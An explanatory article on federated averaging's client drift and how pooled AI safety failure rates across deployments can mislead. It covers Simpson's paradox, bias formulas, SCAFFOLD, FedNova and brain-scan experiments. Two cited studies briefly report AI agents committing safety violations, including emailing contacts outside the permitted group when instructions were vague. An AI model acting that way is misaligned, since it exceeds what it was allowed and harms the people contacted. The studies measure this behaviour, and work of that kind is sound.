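# Client drift in federated averaging and the pooling of AI safety results across deployments

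## Pooled safety results and federated averaging: the terms of the comparison

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server averages the copies. When the clients' data differ, the copies move towards different solutions, and their average can settle away from the model that would be best for the combined data. Researchers call this client drift.

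The way AI companies measure safety resembles federated averaging. One model serves many groups of users, and each group encounters its own failures. The company divides total failures by total use, which gives a single average across groups that may have little in common. How far do the known problems of federated averaging apply to such figures, and where does the comparison fail?

### One model, many deployments

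A company that trains a large language model usually sells it in more than one form. The product menu on Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) lists a chat assistant, a coding tool, extensions for a web browser and office software, and a platform on which other firms build their own products. All of these give access to one family of models, Claude. A *deployment* is one setting in which people use a model, with its own users, instructions, tools and safeguards. A bank's customer-service bot and a programmer's coding agent are separate deployments even if they run on the same model.

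People use different deployments for different work. In a study of research use that Anthropic released in November 2026, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Usage also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on its chat site fell from 24% of traffic to 19% between November and February. Meanwhile, coding kept moving from the chat site to the company's API, which other software uses to call the model.

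There is still demand for a single safety figure. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the question "How safe is a given AI model?" at the core of the policy debate. A developer wants a number to compare with the previous version's before a release. An auditor needs one to check against the developer's claims, and a regulator needs one to compare with a limit. Forty separate rates, one for each product and customer group, would serve all three badly.

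CSET also warns that a good test result may not carry over to real use, partly because outcomes depend on who the users are. It cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect the plans than access to a language model. Models were far weaker then than they are now, but the general point about users still holds.

### The pooled rate

Suppose a developer counts uses and failures in several deployments, where a "use" might be a conversation, a task or a mile driven. Deployment k has nₖ uses and fₖ failures, so its failure rate is rₖ = fₖ / nₖ. Statisticians call the total amount of use during which a failure could have occurred the *exposure*. The *pooled rate* R is the total number of recorded failures divided by N, the total number of recorded uses.

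A deployment's *weight* is its share in an average. If each deployment gets the weight wₖ = nₖ / N, its share of all recorded uses, then

Σ wₖ rₖ = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ / nₖ) = Σ fₖ / N = R.

The nₖ cancel, so averaging the deployment rates with these weights gives exactly the pooled rate R, however much the deployments differ. A developer could delete the individual records, keep only each deployment's rate and number of uses, and still recover R. Other weights give different results. For example, the plain mean of 1.0% and 0.1% is 0.55%, but the pooled rate is 0.19% if the deployment with the lower rate has nine times as much use.

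R may not be the figure that anyone needs, because its weights reflect who happened to use the model or supply data. A safety figure should describe a *target population* of users and uses, such as next year's customers or all the patients in a country's hospitals. An analyst first sorts uses into *strata*, groups of uses that the analyst treats as alike and measures separately, such as those in one language or one city. *Reweighting* then weights each stratum by its share of the target population instead of its share of the data, as when an analyst adjusts driverless-car crash rates for the cities where the cars drove.

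Strata also help to explain why two deployments have different failure rates. The failure rate of deployment k is rₖ = Σₛ pₖₛ rₖₛ, where pₖₛ is the share of stratum s in the deployment and rₖₛ is the failure rate there. A *mix shift* is a difference in how often each kind of use occurs (pₖₛ), while behaviour within each kind stays the same. A *conditional shift* is a difference in behaviour or outcome within the same recorded kind of use, which changes rₖₛ.

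The mix of tasks alone can greatly change a violation rate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports how often agents running on one model, Claude Sonnet, committed a safety violation in four kinds of task. The rate was 2% for system administration, 5% for debugging code, 60% for data handling and 100% for research communications. The experiment had only 182 runs in all, so these percentages are rough. If they are taken at face value, the same agent would have a rate of 11.8% for a customer with nine administration tasks to every research communication, and 90.2% for a customer with the opposite mix.

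*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) provides an example of a conditional shift. Its agents chose contacts from a database and emailed them, and the experimenters held the model, the data, the pressure on the agent and its obligations constant. Agents contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions specified the purpose of the work, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague. If a company's log records both kinds of run as "email outreach", they fall into one stratum, and reweighting by task type cannot remove the difference. If the log also records whether the instructions specified the purpose, the analyst can make two strata, and much of the conditional shift becomes a mix shift, so the distinction between the two depends partly on what the log records.

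Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built a method for separating the two effects. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment is hard to predict, which would be a mix shift. Or people with the same recorded characteristics may be employed at different rates in the two states, which would be a conditional shift. Cai and colleagues test for conditional shift only among kinds of people found in both states, because the others can't be compared. Reweighting has the same limit. It needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of use in the target population also appears in the data. If some kinds are missing, someone has to collect more data.

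### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A developer compares two versions of a model on 100,000 chats each and sorts the chats into two strata.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chats | 10,000 chats, 100 failures (1.0%) | 4,000 chats, 50 failures (1.25%) |
| Coding chats | 90,000 chats, 90 failures (0.1%) | 96,000 chats, 120 failures (0.125%) |
| All chats | 100,000 chats, 190 failures (0.19%) | 100,000 chats, 170 failures (0.17%) |

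The new version fails a quarter more often than the old one in both medical and coding chats, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it is safer. The pooled rate fell because medical chats, which are much riskier, shrank from 10% of use to 4%. With the old mix, the new version's pooled rate would be 0.10 × 1.25% + 0.90 × 0.125% = 0.2375%, a quarter above the old version's 0.19%. Worse behaviour therefore raised the pooled rate by 0.0475 percentage points and the change of mix lowered it by 0.0675, for a net fall of 0.02.

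The comparison could equally use the new mix, on which the old version would have scored 0.136%. The new version's 0.17% is again a quarter higher. When one stratum improves and another deteriorates, the choice of mix can change which version comes out ahead. The 0.17% figure is still correct for a manager who wants to know how many complaints to expect from the new version's current users.

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. According to *De-paradox Tree* (2026), Karl Pearson and colleagues described it in 1899 and Edward Simpson in 1951. *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) gives a real example from American wages between 2000 and 2013. After inflation, the median wage rose by 0.9% overall but fell in every educational group, by between 1.2% and 7.9%. The overall median rose because the number of workers with at least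 a bachelor's degree, who earn more, had grown by a third.

Armstrong and Wattenberg regard milder cases as in some ways more dangerous, because there is no change of sign for the analyst to notice. They add that sometimes the important task is to find out why the mix changed, not to adjust for it. In the invented example, medical users might have left because the answers got worse.

A fixed set of test questions prevents a full reversal. Each stratum keeps the same weight, so if the failure rate rises in every stratum, the pooled rate must rise too. But gains in one stratum can still cancel losses in another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to show less gender bias, then tested them on questions about nine social attributes. On questions about physical appearance, all three models' overall accuracy rose, but their accuracy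 fell on the ambiguous half, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Paraschou and colleagues liken this to Simpson's paradox, which is a little strong, since accuracy on the unambiguous half improved and the overall score is an ordinary average of a gain and a loss. Someone who read only the overall score would still miss the loss.

### Federated averaging in outline

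McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Text typed on a phone is excellent for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages. Copying all of it to a data centre would create a privacy risk, and the data can be large compared with the model. So McMahan and colleagues left the data on the phones and sent the model there.

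Federated averaging trains a model in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data for a number of steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its error. The client then sends back its updated parameters, or the change in them, but keeps its data. The server averages what it receives, usually weighting each client by its share of the training examples, and uses the result to set the starting model for the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, puts a typical phone application at 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

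Clients take several steps before reporting because phones compute quickly and upload slowly. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But it also gives each copy of the model more time to move towards whatever suits its own client. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) explains client drift this way.

The clients' data differ in ways that an evaluator of deployments would recognise. Among other differences, Avent and colleagues list different kinds of input (a mix shift), different correct answers for the same input (a conditional shift), and vastly different amounts of data, which lead to unequal weights. Clients can be institutions as well as phones. Hospitals have trained models together on medical records, and banks on fraud data.

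The rule that raw data stay on the device has recently loosened. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, in which phones upload their training data encrypted. Secure hardware on the server decrypts the data and runs the training, using only programs that Google has published in advance. The engineers who run the system still cannot read what people typed.

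### Averaging, local training and hidden data

In federated averaging, clients train models locally on data that the server cannot inspect, and the server averages the results. A safety evaluation may share only one of these three features, so it matters which feature causes each problem.

McMahan and colleagues write the overall error of a fixed model as the weighted sum of its errors on each client's data, with weights nₖ / n, where nₖ is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total. This is the same exact identity that holds for pooled rates. But the server in federated averaging averages models, and the error of an averaged model is generally not the average of the models' errors.

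Local training has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary safety test, where every deployment runs the same model and nobody changes its parameters during the test. Pooling safety results is more like federated averaging when each customer fine-tunes the model or sets its own alarm threshold before someone averages the results.

Hidden data are a more familiar problem. A developer with full logs can split them as finely as the records allow, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) already separates Claude conversations from API traffic. Outsiders have less data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, while public datasets lean towards casual use.

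In what Avent and colleagues call federated evaluation, the server is in a position like the outsider's. It sends a model to clients held out of training, and they test it on their own data. A regulator similarly might collect one failure rate and one count of uses from each company. It can then compute the pooled rate exactly, but it cannot reweight by language or task, or tell a mix shift from a conditional shift. This problem can arise without local training, as in the new Gboard system, where phones no longer train anything and the operators still see no raw data.

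No published work appears to have compared client drift with pooled safety results, so the comparison still needs to be tested. The nearest thing is an exercise in a textbook, *The Statistical Compass* (2026), which notes that differences between clients can make a privacy-protected estimate converge on something other than the scientific target. Statisticians understood mix effects long before federated learning existed, and one can explain Simpson's paradox without mentioning clients or servers, so the comparison is useful only if it reveals errors in pooled safety figures that the older statistics would miss, or at least makes such errors easier to find.

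## Client drift: why averaging locally trained models can miss the shared optimum

Averaging locally trained models may not produce the model that is best for all clients together, although a pooled failure rate is an exact average of the deployments' own rates. To judge which safety figures could have the same problem, we need to know where in training it arises. An example with two clients and a one-parameter model is enough to show this.

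### One round with two clients

Let the model have a single parameter x, and let client i's *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, be

fᵢ(x) = (aᵢ/2)(x − bᵢ)².

Client i's loss is lowest at x = bᵢ. The *curvature* of the loss, aᵢ, determines how steeply the loss rises as x moves away from bᵢ. Client A has a = 1 and b = 0, and client B has a = 9 and b = 10. They hold equal amounts of data, so the goal is to minimise the plain average of their losses. That average is lowest where the two slopes, or *gradients*, cancel: (x − 0) + 9(x − 10) = 0, which gives x = 9. In general, the shared optimum is Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ aᵢ, the mean of the bᵢ weighted by curvature.

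Now suppose the server already has the right answer, 9, and starts a round of federated averaging (FedAvg) by sending it to both clients. Each client computes its gradient, aᵢ(x − bᵢ), and subtracts s times that gradient from x, where the step size s is 0.1. A's gradient is 9, so A moves to 8.1, and B's gradient is −9, so B moves to 9.9. If both clients report back after this one step, the server averages their values and gets 9 again.

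If A and B each take a second step before the server averages their models, their movements no longer cancel. A's gradient is still 8.1, which moves it down to 7.29. B is already close to its own optimum, so its gradient has shrunk to −0.9 and it moves only to 9.99. The average is now 8.64. If they take five steps before averaging, A reaches 5.31 and B is almost at 10, so the server's new model is 7.66. The next round ends at 7.26, and further rounds converge to 7.09.

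### Where the average settles

Each local step multiplies client i's distance from bᵢ by 1 − s·aᵢ. After K steps the client has therefore covered a fraction

qᵢ = 1 − (1 − s·aᵢ)ᴷ

of the way from x to bᵢ, and it reports x + qᵢ(bᵢ − x). The server's average equals x, so that the model stops moving, only when Σ qᵢ(bᵢ − x) = 0. Solving for x gives the resting point:

x = Σ qᵢbᵢ / Σ qᵢ.

This is again a weighted mean of the bᵢ, but with weights qᵢ in place of the curvatures aᵢ.

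| Local steps per round (K) | Weight of A | Weight of B | Resting point | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 29.1% | 70.9% | 7.09 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 6.06 | 44.2 |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | 5 | 62.5 |

With one local step, qᵢ is s·aᵢ, so the step size cancels and the weights are correct. With very many steps, every qᵢ approaches 1 because each client reaches its own best point, and the server ends up with the plain mean of 0 and 10. B should get nine tenths of the weight because its loss is steeper, but B stops at 10 while A keeps moving towards 0, which raises A's weight to one half.

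If all clients have the same curvature, all the qᵢ are equal too. The resting point and the shared optimum are then both the plain mean of the bᵢ, so the bias disappears for any number of local steps. It also disappears if all clients have the same bᵢ. The average can therefore miss the shared optimum only if the clients differ in both curvature and bᵢ.

Both clients use all their data, take the same number of steps and join every round, so the error is not due to chance. Unequal numbers of steps and missing clients cause further errors.

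### Why a single step is exact

The reason is easiest to see if the model is a line through the origin, which predicts an outcome y as x times an input u. With squared error, a client's curvature a is the mean of u² over its examples, and its gradient is x·mean(u²) − mean(uy). Both terms are means over examples, so if the server weights each client's gradient by its number of examples, the average is exactly the gradient on all the data, just as weighting each deployment's failure rate by its use gives the pooled rate.

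After several local steps, the client's result is no longer a mean over examples, because it contains the factor (1 − s·a)ᴷ, which raises a quantity that depends on the client's data to the power K. After very many steps, the client reports b, which is mean(uy)/mean(u²), and an average of such ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The server could avoid the error here by asking each client for its two means, combining them across clients, and dividing once. But in a model with many parameters, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is far too large to send.

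*A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) adds that a single averaged step is exact only if every client applies the same transformation to its gradient. Many popular training methods rescale gradients before taking a step, and if the scale factors differ between clients, the averaged step can be wrong. At x = 9 in the example, the gradients 9 and −9 cancel. If A halves its gradient and B does not, the average becomes −2.25, and the server moves away from the optimum.

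### The worst case, and a correction

The server can reduce the bias by having clients take smaller and smaller steps, which moves the resting point back towards the optimum. Smaller steps also slow training, and Karimireddy and colleagues worked out in 2020 by how much.

*Gradient dissimilarity* measures how much the clients differ. It is bounded if there are constants G and B such that, at every x, the mean of the clients' squared gradient norms is at most G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖², where f is the average loss. The gradient of f is zero at the shared optimum, so G² must be at least the mean of the clients' squared gradient norms there, which is 81 in the example.

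The proof uses two clients with losses μx² + Gx and −Gx. Their average is (μ/2)x², which has its optimum at 0, where the clients' gradients, G and −G, cancel. After one local step they no longer cancel, because the first client's gradient shrinks while the second's stays at −G. Larger steps increase this drift, and smaller steps slow progress toward the optimum. Even with the best step size, the error after R rounds is at least of order G²/(μR²), unless the starting error was already smaller.

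So for these losses, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many rounds, whereas ordinary gradient descent would reduce it by a constant factor every round. The result holds with every client taking part and no random noise, as long as clients take at least two local steps and the server uses their average unchanged. It does not cover a server that scales up the average change while its clients take tiny steps, because each round of that method approaches a single averaged gradient step as the local steps shrink.

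Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a correction called SCAFFOLD. Each client keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient at the server's model, and the server keeps the average c of these estimates. At every local step, the client subtracts its own estimate from its gradient gᵢ and adds the average, giving gᵢ − cᵢ + c. In the example, the estimates at the shared optimum, x = 9, are 9 and −9, with an average of 0. Both corrected gradients are therefore zero, and neither client moves, however many local steps it takes. However, each client has to store its estimate between rounds and send the server an extra set of numbers as large as the model.

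The main experiment used images of handwritten characters, divided among 100 clients, with a fifth of the clients joining each round. In the hardest version, each client received images sorted by label, so it had only a few kinds of character. Other versions shuffled some or all of the images first. The table gives the number of rounds that a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) here means that each client computes one gradient per round and the server averages the gradients.

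| Method | Passes over local data per round | Sorted by label | 10% shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

On sorted data, more local training made FedAvg slower, as the theory predicts. Shuffling only a tenth of the images reversed this effect, and FedAvg with 20 passes then needed 18 rounds, compared with 365 for SGD. In a smaller test with a neural network, FedAvg beat SGD even on sorted data, reaching 78.7% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, compared with 76.6% for SGD and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD. The worst case can occur, but it may require rather extreme data.

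### Average drift at optimum

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) observe that FedAvg works very well on many realistic tasks where the theory predicts trouble, and that SCAFFOLD often does no better. They attribute this mismatch to the theory's use of gradient dissimilarity, which adds up the sizes of the clients' disagreements and so ignores the possibility that they cancel when the server averages them.

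Their alternative is the *average drift at optimum*. Every client starts at the shared optimum and takes K local steps. The measure is the average of the clients' movements, divided by s·K to give movement per unit of step. It is zero if the movements cancel, however far each client moved.

In the example with K = 5, the average moves from 9 to 7.66 in one round, so the drift is 1.34/0.5 = 2.69. If both clients instead have a curvature of 5 and their best points stay at 0 and 10, the shared optimum is 5 and the gradients there are 25 and −25. The average drift falls to zero and FedAvg finds the optimum exactly, even though gradient dissimilarity rises from 81 to 625, which suggests a much harder problem.

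Wang and colleagues then describe a class of problems in which drift should be small. All clients share one labelling rule, so the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes everywhere, and the clients differ only in which inputs they see. Between deployments, this would be a mix shift without a conditional shift. If the true rule is linear with some random noise, and the model is linear too, each client's best point differs from the true one only because of noise in its own sample. As the number of clients grows, these errors average out and FedAvg converges to the true rule. More local steps make it converge faster.

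The result holds only if the model can represent the rule. In another invented case, the outcome is always u², but the model is still a straight line through the origin. One client only sees u = 1, where the best slope is 1. Another only sees u = 3, where the outcome is 9 and the best slope is 3. Their curvatures are 1 and 9, as before. The best shared slope is 2.8, but with s = 0.1 and five local steps FedAvg settles at 2.42. A pure mix shift can therefore still cause drift. Both clients follow the same rule, but the average is biased because the best slope depends on which part of the curve a client sees.

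Wang and colleagues also measured drift on two standard datasets, Federated EMNIST (handwritten characters) and Stack Overflow posts (used for next-word prediction). They first trained a model centrally to approximate the shared optimum, then had the clients train from that model. As the number of local steps grew, the average drift stayed close to zero, while the older bound, which ignores cancellation, kept rising. Midway through a real FedAvg run on the handwriting data, the older bound was about ten times the quantity it bounds.

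These measurements don't contradict the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, which shows only that bad cases exist. But they do mean that a large difference between two sites' data is not enough to conclude that averaging their models will fail. Someone would have to measure the average movement, or at least know that the sites differ in curvature as well as in which model fits them best. Where the drift is large, Wang and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each client instead of looking for a better way to average.

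### How large the bias is

For small steps there is a compact formula. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, show that the resting point differs from the shared optimum by approximately

s(K − 1)/2 × (1/ā) × mean of (aᵢ − ā)gᵢ,

where gᵢ is client i's gradient at the shared optimum, aᵢ is its curvature there, and ā is the average curvature. (This is the version for one parameter. They prove it for any number.) The formula contains everything from the example. The factor K − 1 makes the bias vanish with one local step. The mean of (aᵢ − ā)gᵢ is a covariance, so it is zero if the curvatures are equal, if the gradients are zero, or if the two are simply unrelated across clients. The last case explains why drift can be small even when clients differ in every way.

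For clients A and B, ā is 5 and the covariance is −36, so the predicted bias is −3.6·s(K − 1). A step size of 0.1 is too large for this approximation to hold. With s = 0.01 and K = 5, the predicted bias places the model 0.144 below the optimum, and the exact figure is 0.153.

If the losses are not quadratic, equal curvature at the optimum removes only this leading term. Clients normally compute each gradient from a small random sample of their data, and the resulting noise causes a second bias. When curvature varies with x, the noise shifts the average away from the shared optimum in a consistent direction, even if all clients have identical data. The leading term of this second bias does not depend on the number of local steps and is inversely proportional to the number of clients.

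Mangold and colleagues use the formula to cancel most of the error. Because the bias is nearly proportional to the step size, they train once with step s and once with step 2s, then double the first result and subtract the second. For A and B with five local steps, a step of 0.01 gives 8.847 and a step of 0.02 gives 8.675. Combining them gives 9.018 and cuts the error from 0.153 to 0.018. In their experiments with ten clients, this method worked better than SCAFFOLD when the data were noisy but similar, and worse when clients differed strongly.

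Later theory has mostly confirmed the role of curvature. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) finds that for quadratic losses, FedAvg settles at the solution of a reweighted least-squares problem, in which the number and size of the local steps determine the weights. The qᵢ above are these weights in the one-parameter case. Outside special cases, no simple formula exists for the point where FedAvg settles once clients take more than one local step and have no optimum in common, according to *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024).

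*What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier result from strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, to all convex losses, which may have flat stretches. It compares FedAvg with a method that computes the same number of gradients but, in each round, computes them all at the same point and averages them. One part of that method's error shrinks only with more rounds. In FedAvg, the matching part also shrinks with more local steps, but the error gains two terms, one proportional to the difference in curvature between clients and the other to their gradients at the shared optimum. If both terms are small, FedAvg does better. The paper also proves lower bounds that nearly match, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee much.

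Sun and Tao warn against using disagreement between clients as a proxy for bias. At a shared optimum, clients may pull hard in opposite directions and still cancel out, as A and B do at 9. Clients can also agree closely because they share the same error. Sun and Tao cite published image experiments in which a smaller discrepancy between clients came with lower accuracy.

### Drift in neural networks

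The formulas apply loosely at best to neural networks, whose losses are complicated. Researchers have instead used experiments to find which parts of a network drift affects most. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, trained an image classifier with FedAvg and compared the clients' updates layer by layer. The early layers, which extract features such as shapes and textures, stayed fairly similar across clients. The updates differed most in the final layers, which turn those features into a decision. They applied the SCAFFOLD correction to the final layers alone and reached the same accuracy as existing methods in fewer rounds.

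*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) reports a similar result from training on ten kinds of image with ten clients. The averaged model was 68.3% accurate when the data was divided evenly. When most clients saw only a few of the ten kinds, accuracy fell to 43.1%, and the model did not recognise a single cat or deer. The researchers then froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer on the full, pooled training set, which raised accuracy to 64.7%. Most of the information needed to recognise the images had survived the averaging, but the averaged final layer could no longer use it. Retraining that layer on only 200 balanced images raised accuracy to 53.3%. The main experiments used networks with nearly all connections removed, but full networks showed the same pattern.

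The design of the final layer also affects how much accuracy is lost when clients' data differ. Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, froze a large pretrained image model and had 100 clients train only a final layer for 100 kinds of image. They tested three very uneven ways of dividing the data, in one of which each client had a single kind. Averaged over the three, a standard final layer, in which the categories compete for one prediction, kept 56.3% of the accuracy it reached on evenly divided data. Giving each category its own independent yes-or-no classifier raised the figure to 95.4%, and adding a two-stage training schedule raised it to 95.9%. The averaging method was plain FedAvg throughout. In the standard design, a client with no cat images still trains the model to predict "not a cat" for every image, and independent classifiers avoid this. Park and colleagues also report that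 two rival methods kept only 10.1% and 34.5%, but these used different underlying models, so that comparison is less informative.

### Means and fitted quantities

When pooling safety results, it is useful to distinguish averaging means from averaging anything fitted to local data. A failure rate is a mean over uses of a fixed model, so its weights can be wrong for the target population, but client drift cannot affect it.

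Many safety tools contain fitted parts. A company may tune the score at which a content filter blocks a message, or adjust a *grader*, the program or model that judges whether an answer was harmful, to agree with local reviewers. It may also train a small classifier on top of a frozen language model to catch dangerous requests, which is close to what Park and colleagues' clients did. If each deployment fits these parts to its own data and someone then averages the thresholds or parameters, the result can be wrong for all the deployments taken together, even though each fitted its own correctly.

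A hypothetical filter gives every message a risk score. A tutoring product and a coding product with equal traffic both use it, and each sets its threshold to block 1% of harmless messages. In the tutoring product, the share of harmless messages above a given score starts at 100% at zero and falls tenfold with every 20 points. In the coding product, where harmless messages more often look alarming, it starts at the same point but falls tenfold with every 40 points. The correct thresholds are therefore 40 for tutoring and 80 for coding.

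The head office averages the two thresholds and applies the result, 60, everywhere. The filter now blocks 0.1% of harmless messages in tutoring and 3.2% in coding, or 1.6% overall. Blocking 1% of all harmless messages would take a common threshold of about 68.3. Both products had correctly reported a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% using their own thresholds. The error comes from averaging the thresholds, because a threshold depends nonlinearly on the data.

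Statisticians could explain this without federated learning, since a percentile of combined data is generally not the average of the separate percentiles. Client drift adds an explanation of the cases in between. Deployments often start from a common default and adjust it a little, like clients that take a few local steps. In the model with two clients, the bias grew with the amount of local adjustment between averages. It is reasonable to expect something similar when sites tune their safeguards and a central team periodically merges them, but the evidence so far comes from training image and text models, not from merging thresholds or graders.

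The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to share means measured at a common setting and do the fitting once. The head office can propose a threshold, collect the share of harmless messages that each product would block at it, and average those rates. At a threshold of 68.3, the rates would be 0.04% for the tutoring product and 1.96% for the coding product, which average to 1%. If the first proposal misses the target, the head office adjusts it and repeats the process. This doesn't require sharing any messages, and the average is exact because it combines plain rates. The rates would also show that a common threshold treats the two products very differently, and the head office might decide to keep 40 and 80 after all.

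## Brain-tumour scans from many hospitals: how unequal participation changes the weights

Unlike the two clients in the earlier example, real clients seldom take the same number of training steps and join every round. A hospital with a large archive may do eighty times as much training per round as a small one, and some hospitals never join. Both differences change how much each client counts in the shared model, usually without anyone choosing the new weights.

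The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) project is a good test case. Its 2022 dataset contains 1,251 MRI scans of gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, and records which of 23 hospitals each scan came from. Two hospitals hold 71% of the scans, while more than 61% of the hospitals hold fewer than 15 each. The model's task is to outline the whole tumour and two regions inside it.

### Which hospitals lose

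Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2024), in *Federated brain tumor segmentation*, used this dataset to compare methods of federated training. Each hospital was a client, and in the standard version of FedAvg all 23 took part in each of 300 rounds. In every round, each hospital trained on its own scans once, in batches of four, and the server weighted the result by the hospital's number of scans. For comparison, Manthe and colleagues trained the same network on all the scans in one place. They ran the experiment five times, each time holding back a different fifth of each hospital's scans for testing, so that every scan was tested once.

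They scored the outlines mainly by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect match scores 1.

| Training method | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|
| All scans in one place | 0.903 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.897 |
| FedAvg, weighted by size, one pass per round | 0.891 |
| FedAvg, weighted by size, ten steps per round | 0.889 |
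| FedNova (explained below) | 0.877 |
| FedAvg, equal weights, one pass per round | 0.871 |
| Largest hospital training alone | 0.871 |

Standard FedAvg came within 0.012 of centralised training overall, but did significantly worse at hospitals 3, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Hospitals 12 to 15 had only low-grade tumours, which are less aggressive and show up less clearly after an injection of contrast dye. Even the centralised model did worse at these five hospitals than elsewhere, and FedAvg widened the gap. On one scan from hospital 13, the FedAvg model missed a large part of the tumour core.

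Such losses barely change the overall score because it is a mean over scans, and the two largest hospitals supply 71% of them. If hospitals that together supply 5% of the scans each lost 0.1, the overall mean would fall by only 0.005. Manthe and colleagues chose this mean because it matches the training objective, and they also published the scores by hospital.

They attribute the uneven loss to FedAvg "doubly" favouring hospitals with many scans. The largest hospital took 82 training steps per round, while a hospital with four training scans would take one, so the larger hospital's model moves further before the server averages the models. The server then gives the larger hospital's update 82 times the weight. If each step moves the model by a similar amount, the large hospital has about 6,700 times the influence of the small one.

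### More steps, more weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, had already worked out this effect in general. Suppose client i should have weight pᵢ and takes τᵢ local steps per round. For small steps, FedAvg behaves as if the client's weight were

wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ.

The server ends up minimising a weighted sum of the clients' losses that differs from the intended one. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch *objective inconsistency*. Clients with more data take more steps if training lasts a fixed number of passes, and clients with faster computers do so if it lasts a fixed time.

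Two clients, A and B, are meant to have equal weight, but A takes 2 steps per round and B takes 8. With very small steps, their actual weights are 20% and 80%. If their losses are ½x² and ½(x − 10)², the best shared model is at x = 5, but FedAvg settles at x = 8. These losses have equal curvature, so the drift described in the previous section would vanish if both clients took the same number of steps. Reducing the step size does not remove the error caused by unequal step counts, because B's weight is about 75% at a step size of 0.1 and approaches 80% as the steps get smaller.

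Wang and colleagues proposed a correction called FedNova, short for federated normalised averaging. The server divides each client's movement Δᵢ by its number of steps, averages the results with the intended weights, and multiplies by the average number of steps:

change in the shared model = (Σ pᵢτᵢ) × Σ pᵢ(Δᵢ/τᵢ).

In the example, if the model starts at the optimum, x = 5, and the step size s is very small, A moves by about −10s and B by about +40s, so plain averaging shifts the model by +15s. FedNova instead averages the movements per step, −5s and +5s, which cancel, so the model stays at the optimum. With larger steps the correction is only approximate, because a client's later steps are shorter than its first. At a step size of 0.1, FedNova settles at about 4.28 and FedAvg at 7.50.

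In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues divided a standard set of images unevenly among 16 clients, which each took between 16 and 408 steps per round. FedNova raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. When the number of local passes also varied at random, FedNova raised it from 64.2% to 73.2%. When the clients also used a SCAFFOLD-type correction, FedNova made no difference, and accuracy was 74.7% with or without it.

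On the brain scans, FedNova lowered the mean score from 0.891 to 0.877, although it tended to help hospitals 12 to 15. The number of steps here was proportional to the number of scans, so dividing by the steps cancelled the size weights and made FedNova an equal-weight average with a larger server step. Two FedAvg variants that avoid counting size twice, one with equal weights and one with ten steps for every hospital, also had lower mean scores than standard FedAvg.

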